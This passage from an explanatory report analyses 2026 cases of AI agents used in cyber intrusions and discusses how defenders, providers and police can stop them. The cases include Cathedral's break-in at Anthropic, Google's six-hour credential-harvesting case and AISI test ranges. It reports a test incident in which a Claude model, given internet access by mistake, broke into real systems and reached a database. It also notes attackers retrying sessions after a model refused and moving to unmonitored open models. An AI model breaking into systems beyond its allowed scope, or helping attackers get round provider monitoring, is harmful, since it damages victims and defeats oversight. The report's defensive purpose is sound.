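Герцен reports in *Стартап взломал Anthropic с помощью ИИ-агентов за 12 часов* that the agents got in through flaws in another company's software. The exposed material included meeting notes, Slack messages, and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said the intruders did not reach its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or customers' conversations with Claude.

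Герцен writes that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, so this was not an ordinary authorised test. But Cathedral reported what it had found, which suggests that it broke in to expose a weakness rather than to steal.

This is the only break-in discussed here in which defenders are known to have been active. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The detection evidently came too late to keep the agents away from the data, but it may have kept them from going further, since a single day is not long to explore a large company.

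The case is good evidence that agents can help break into a well-resourced technology company, but it is less useful for judging autonomy. People at Cathedral chose the target and set up the agents, but neither company has published how often someone approved or corrected a step, so the right grade for who was in charge is "not stated". The "under 12 hours" is Cathedral's own figure for finding a way in, and a startup that sells security has a reason to emphasise how quickly its agents work.

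### Google's six-hour case

Evidence from actual criminals is the most relevant, but there is the least of it. On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group that appeared to be after money and used agents to collect thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. The evidence came from investigators at Mandiant, a Google business that examines systems after break-ins.

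SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. They then built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, instructions for the agents, and prepared playbooks that drove the scanning and credential theft. Two jobs, fixing problems and switching between internet addresses, ran without an operator.

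Fixing problems is more interesting than harvesting credentials, because an ordinary scanning program such as frkoo's can also harvest them by the thousand, but somebody has to repair it when it meets an error its author didn't foresee. CyberInsider, a security news site, describes the agents in Google's case as resolving errors in real time. If that is right, the attacker had automated one of the tasks that most often requires a person to step in.

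It is less clear whether agents also carried out the first break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* writes that the attackers used agents to compromise the cloud system as well, and places everything within the six hours. SiliconANGLE puts the break-in before the framework existed. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* quotes Google's description of "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", which covers only the harvesting. The safer reading is the narrower one, in which agents worked from a system that somebody had already broken into, possibly by hand.

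"Agent-enabled" is also a weaker term than "autonomous", which The Hacker News used in its headline *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). One person could have supervised the whole operation, since it took less than a working day. By the standard used for the September cases, troubleshooting and address switching were unattended, and the rest of the credential harvesting is graded "not stated".

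John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's group, said criminals would be drawn to attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". No account of the case mentions a defender intervening during the six hours. Speed may have mattered more than stealth, because an attacker who finishes before anyone reads the alerts doesn't need to avoid triggering them.

Google's view of the trend seems to have changed during the autumn. In September it thought the shift towards self-directed attacks was gradual, according to SecurityBrief Asia. At the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. By mid-November the group's next threat tracker carried the heading "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". These sources cover the tools attackers have adopted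 but don't show how closely attackers supervise them.

### What carries over to the September cases

| Case | Who ran it | What people supplied | What the AI did alone | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | AISI | The simulated network, the goal and, by mistake, extra access | Took over the network | None |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | Anthropic and Irregular | A hacking task, a fictional target and, by mistake, an internet connection | Found real systems, broke in and, in one incident, reached a database | None reported |
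| October break-in at Anthropic | Cathedral | The target and the agents | Not stated | Yes, Anthropic detected part of the activity |
| Google's six-hour case | A criminal group | Playbooks, instructions and probably access to a cloud system | Fixed errors and switched addresses, at least | None reported |

The Zero Energy result applies least to the September cases, because those attackers used other, mostly older models and Anthropic had disrupted their campaigns months before AISI published the result. An older range called The Last Ones is a better guide. It imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

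An agent that stalls halfway can still be useful to a criminal. Someone who checks on Opus 4.6 every few hours, sees what has gone wrong and suggests another approach could get much further than the model did alone in the test. That would be supervised work, the grade that best fits most of the September break-ins, so the test makes those grades more plausible.

AISI's test may also understate what the attackers' models could do. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Its runs had a generous limit, but an attacker with stolen keys has little reason to set one. An attacker can also pick an easier target than the one in the test.

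The incident with Opus 4.7 is the best evidence that unattended intrusion was possible with the kind of model these attackers had. It happened before the end of July, within the period the September report covers, and involved a real company and a model from the Opus family, though not necessarily the version the attackers used. Claude got in, collected credentials and reached the data, which covers most of steps 2 to 5. It didn't keep access for months or sell anything, and several hundred rows is far less than the terabyte that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took from one victim.

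How far this applies depends on the attacker. An agent that breaks into one in ten weakly protected companies by itself would be worth running all night for the ShinyHunters affiliates, who could tolerate many failures. It would have been much less useful to the Russian spies, who wanted to get into particular ministries and drone makers.

None of these cases shows that an attacker in September chose to leave an agent alone. Testers avoid intervening because they want to measure what the model can do alone. A criminal has no such reason and may step in out of greed, impatience or fear of being caught. The affiliate behind the 34-hour token theft might have checked on its agents every twenty minutes even if they could have done the whole job themselves.

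The outside evidence shows that by the summer of 2026, a reader could no longer safely assume that an AI breaking into a poorly defended company needed a person for the steps an account leaves out. That assumption was reasonable in 2025. Where Anthropic doesn't say who moved from one machine to the next, it could have been a person or an agent, so the grade remains "not stated".

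## Where such campaigns can be stopped

An agent that runs unattended still needs access to a model and a credential or weakness that lets it into the victim's systems. Its operator controls neither, so the AI provider and the victim can interrupt the steps that ran mostly without people. A criminal operator also needs someone to pay for the data. Police and payment companies have a better chance of stopping extortion and resale, which people handled themselves.

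### What a ban can do

Closing an attacker's account stops every agent running on it, whatever step each one has reached. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and to the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007, and added monitoring to catch further activity.

Banning an attacker from Claude doesn't stop programs that no longer need it. If the jobs that copied cloud storage for the Russian spies of GTG-20006 were ordinary scripts, they could have kept running after the ban until each victim cancelled the stolen access. So the provider has to warn victims as well as ban the attacker.

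The provider may even be able to warn targets before a break-in, because attackers give their agents target lists. Anthropic tracked 42 targets of the hacktivist GTG-50029, who got into at least 14, so a warning might have helped up to 28 others. Anthropic says it contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It doesn't say whether it warned the hacktivist's remaining targets.

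Detecting an attack is harder, since a professional tester and a thief can send the same request. The study of 832 banned accounts suggests that AI moving from machine to machine is a useful sign, since few of those users had it do this and those who did were among the riskiest. A provider could pause an agent at that point and ask for proof that the network's owner had agreed to a test. This would annoy some legitimate testers, but it would restore a pause that GTG-50020 removed when it set its tools to exploit weaknesses without asking.

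### Stolen keys and open models

Banning an account is less effective when the attacker uses a stolen key, because the account belongs to a paying customer who has done nothing wrong. The provider can disable the key instead, but the attacker may have others. The three campaigns that Anthropic calls the most autonomous all used stolen keys, so bans were probably weakest against the attackers who relied most on agents.

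Even cancelling a key may not help for long. In one scheme Anthropic describes, criminals advertised cheap access to AI models and got customers to install a fake program that copied their logins. When a customer reset a stolen login, the program sent the criminals the new one.

An attacker can also avoid monitored models by downloading an open model and running it on their own computers, where no company sees the requests or can close an account. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security firm CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. Eric Loui, an analyst at the firm, said that older models with weak safeguards worked well enough for many attackers, and that if a model refused, they could start a new session and try again.

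Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw, apparently unattended.

Moving to a weaker model may still hinder an attacker. An agent that gets stuck more often needs more human help, so a ban could make a campaign less autonomous without ending it.

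Taking down an agent framework isn't a reliable solution either. ARTEX, the testing framework that both state and criminal groups have abused, disappeared from GitHub on 8 October 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that about 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, and the number might have been higher if ARTEX had stayed on GitHub, but the removal didn't stop it from spreading.

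### Limiting what a stolen credential opens

Anthropic advises organisations to protect their AI keys as seriously as the credentials for their live systems. In practice, this would mean keeping keys out of app code, watching for unusual use and giving each key a spending limit. A limit is particularly useful against agents, which use a lot of computing unsupervised. Dozens of subagents can't run for long on a key capped at $50 a day, even if its owner never notices the theft.

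Organisations can also limit how much each credential opens. One ShinyHunters affiliate turned a single developer token into full control of a cloud system, which would have been much harder if the token had opened only one project. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that allow only a specific task. (The bureau writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

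Making tokens expire quickly helps less if the thief can renew them, as GTG-20006 did with scheduled jobs. The victim then has to cancel the permission that allows the renewal. Changing the stolen credential may not be enough, because an intruder can create new ones, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. The victim also has to find every key, session and account that the intruder added.

### Watching the data

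GTG-20006 designed its agents to rebuild malware whenever a security product recognised it, so a defender who relies on fixed signatures could always be one version behind. Some attackers don't need malware, and the FBI warns that they are taking over service accounts and tokens whose activity blends in with normal business.

The theft is harder to disguise, because an attacker who wants all of a company's customer records has to read them all. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates moved data out through six types of channel, including consumer cloud storage, Telegram and ordinary bulk requests to the victim's own interfaces. Since blocking one type would leave five others open, it makes more sense to watch the database and raise an alarm when an account exports far more than usual.

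In July 2026, Microsoft made this easier for companies that keep customer records in Salesforce. They often connect other programs to those records. Once someone approves a program, it can use a token to read the data without anyone signing in each time. ShinyHunters abused these connections in a campaign that affected up to 700 victims over a year, according to reports cited in SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026). Microsoft found that the thefts often looked like normal use, so tools that check for suspicious sign-ins frequently missed them.

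Microsoft's security product now receives Salesforce activity records almost as events happen and shows which connected program was responsible. It can raise an alert about unusual exports or about a program that connects from a new address. To help prevent theft, it now also lists what each program is allowed to do, highlights those with powerful permissions and finds those unused for 90 days or more. It also gives each program a risk score from 0 to 100, and a company can set a score that triggers an alert or an automatic action.

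Removing unused programs may be the easiest improvement, since it costs almost nothing and leaves thieves fewer tokens to steal. Only companies that also use Salesforce's event monitoring can get the faster records. Microsoft hasn't published figures on how many thefts the changes have stopped. The changes should work about as well against an agent as against a person, because an unusually large export stands out either way.

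### Responding within two or three hours

The fastest attacks among Anthropic's examples took two to three hours. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m., an analyst might take half an hour to understand it, an hour to reach the system's owner and another hour to get permission to shut the system down. By then it would be 4.30, and the attacker might have finished.

Organisations have to authorise automatic defences in advance. The FBI recommends that they set up their systems to cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the case afterwards.

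Automatic responses can also lock out real employees or shut down a service that customers need. The risk is greater if the responses rely on published lists of attackers' addresses. The FBI warns that an address on its list may now belong to a harmless user, and Microsoft found that two of the addresses in its July report belonged to a researcher. A company could reduce the damage by automating only actions that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a token for an hour.

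A fixed rule can do this without an AI defender, for example by suspending a token that suddenly exports a hundred times its usual amount. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that autonomous AI defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Attacking agents are also easier to notice because they try so many things so quickly, although the NCSC expects that this could change if future frameworks are built for stealth.

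A response within three hours could also limit a longer theft. The ShinyHunters affiliate who copied 2,100 sets of access tokens took about 34 hours. If the affiliate copied them at a steady rate, which is only a guess, cutting off access after three hours would have limited the loss to about 185 sets.

The attackers' approvals are unlikely to give defenders much extra time, since an approval could take only minutes in the 2025 espionage campaign.

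### Extortion and resale

Getting paid takes longer than breaking in. The fastest break-ins took three hours at most, while ShinyHunters has given victims 72 hours to pay. During that time, the victim can call the police and decide not to pay. If it pays in Bitcoin, investigators can try to trace the money, and an exchange may be able to freeze it when the thieves try to convert it into ordinary currency.

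Thieves who sell data also depend on other companies. frkoo's shop for stolen payment cards needed a web address, which the registrar could suspend, and used Telegram to reach customers, which Telegram could stop by banning the shop. frkoo could open another shop but would have to win back the customers.

Arrests remove people with experience and contacts, who may be harder to replace than an AI agent. But arrests haven't been enough to end ShinyHunters.

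Reducing what thieves earn also deters them less when their attacks are automated. An attack that takes only a couple of hours of someone's attention may still be worthwhile when nine victims in ten refuse to pay.

None of this gets stolen data back. It would also have done little against the spies of GTG-20006, who wanted information, or the hacktivist, who published the data for political reasons. Stopping them depends much more on the provider and the victims.

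### Whether the attacks were new

Anthropic writes that none of the operations "depended on some entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen". But its heading for the hacktivist's undocumented WordPress flaw begins "Novel exploitation". GTG-10007's agents also found previously unknown flaws, though no known break-in relied on them.

The statement is accurate if "technique" means a general kind of attack and "depended" refers to a whole campaign, since the hacktivist broke into most victims' systems in other ways. But that doesn't mean existing defences would have been enough. An alert about a new administrator account would have been more useful to the owners of the WordPress sites than a list of known flaws, because the alert works without knowing how the intruder got in.

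Microsoft doesn't consider GTG-20006's sign-in trick fundamentally new, but thinks victims may be more likely to believe the request when it appears as they connect to hotel Wi-Fi.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, says that none of the weaknesses involved in more recent attacks were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. It adds that attackers could now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, likewise says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that agent frameworks change neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target.

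These conclusions come from attacks that somebody noticed. Investigators may miss a break-in that used an unknown flaw, or fail to work out how it happened, so such cases are probably underrepresented. "Preventable" attacks can still be hard to prevent, since many organisations have decades of old systems to repair.

The NCSC sounded more alarmed on 1 December, after two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest test network. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to install security fixes within hours. Its November view was about attacks that had already happened, not what the newest models could do, so the two don't conflict.

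### The rise in attacks since September

The NCSC also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The FBI says attackers around the world have used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It describes a shift towards "largely automated" attacks but doesn't say how many incidents there were. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the work. Skinner notes that the FBI didn't identify anyone responsible or announce any arrests.

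Neither warning shows that the attackers in Anthropic's September report caused the later rise. Anthropic had disrupted their operations by the end of August. PentAGI appears in both the NCSC's list of frameworks and Anthropic's report, but anyone can download it, so this doesn't connect the two sets of attacks. The NCSC says recent attackers have used cheap open models and illegal resellers of AI access. Some of the people Anthropic banned may have switched to these and carried on, but nobody has published evidence that any did.
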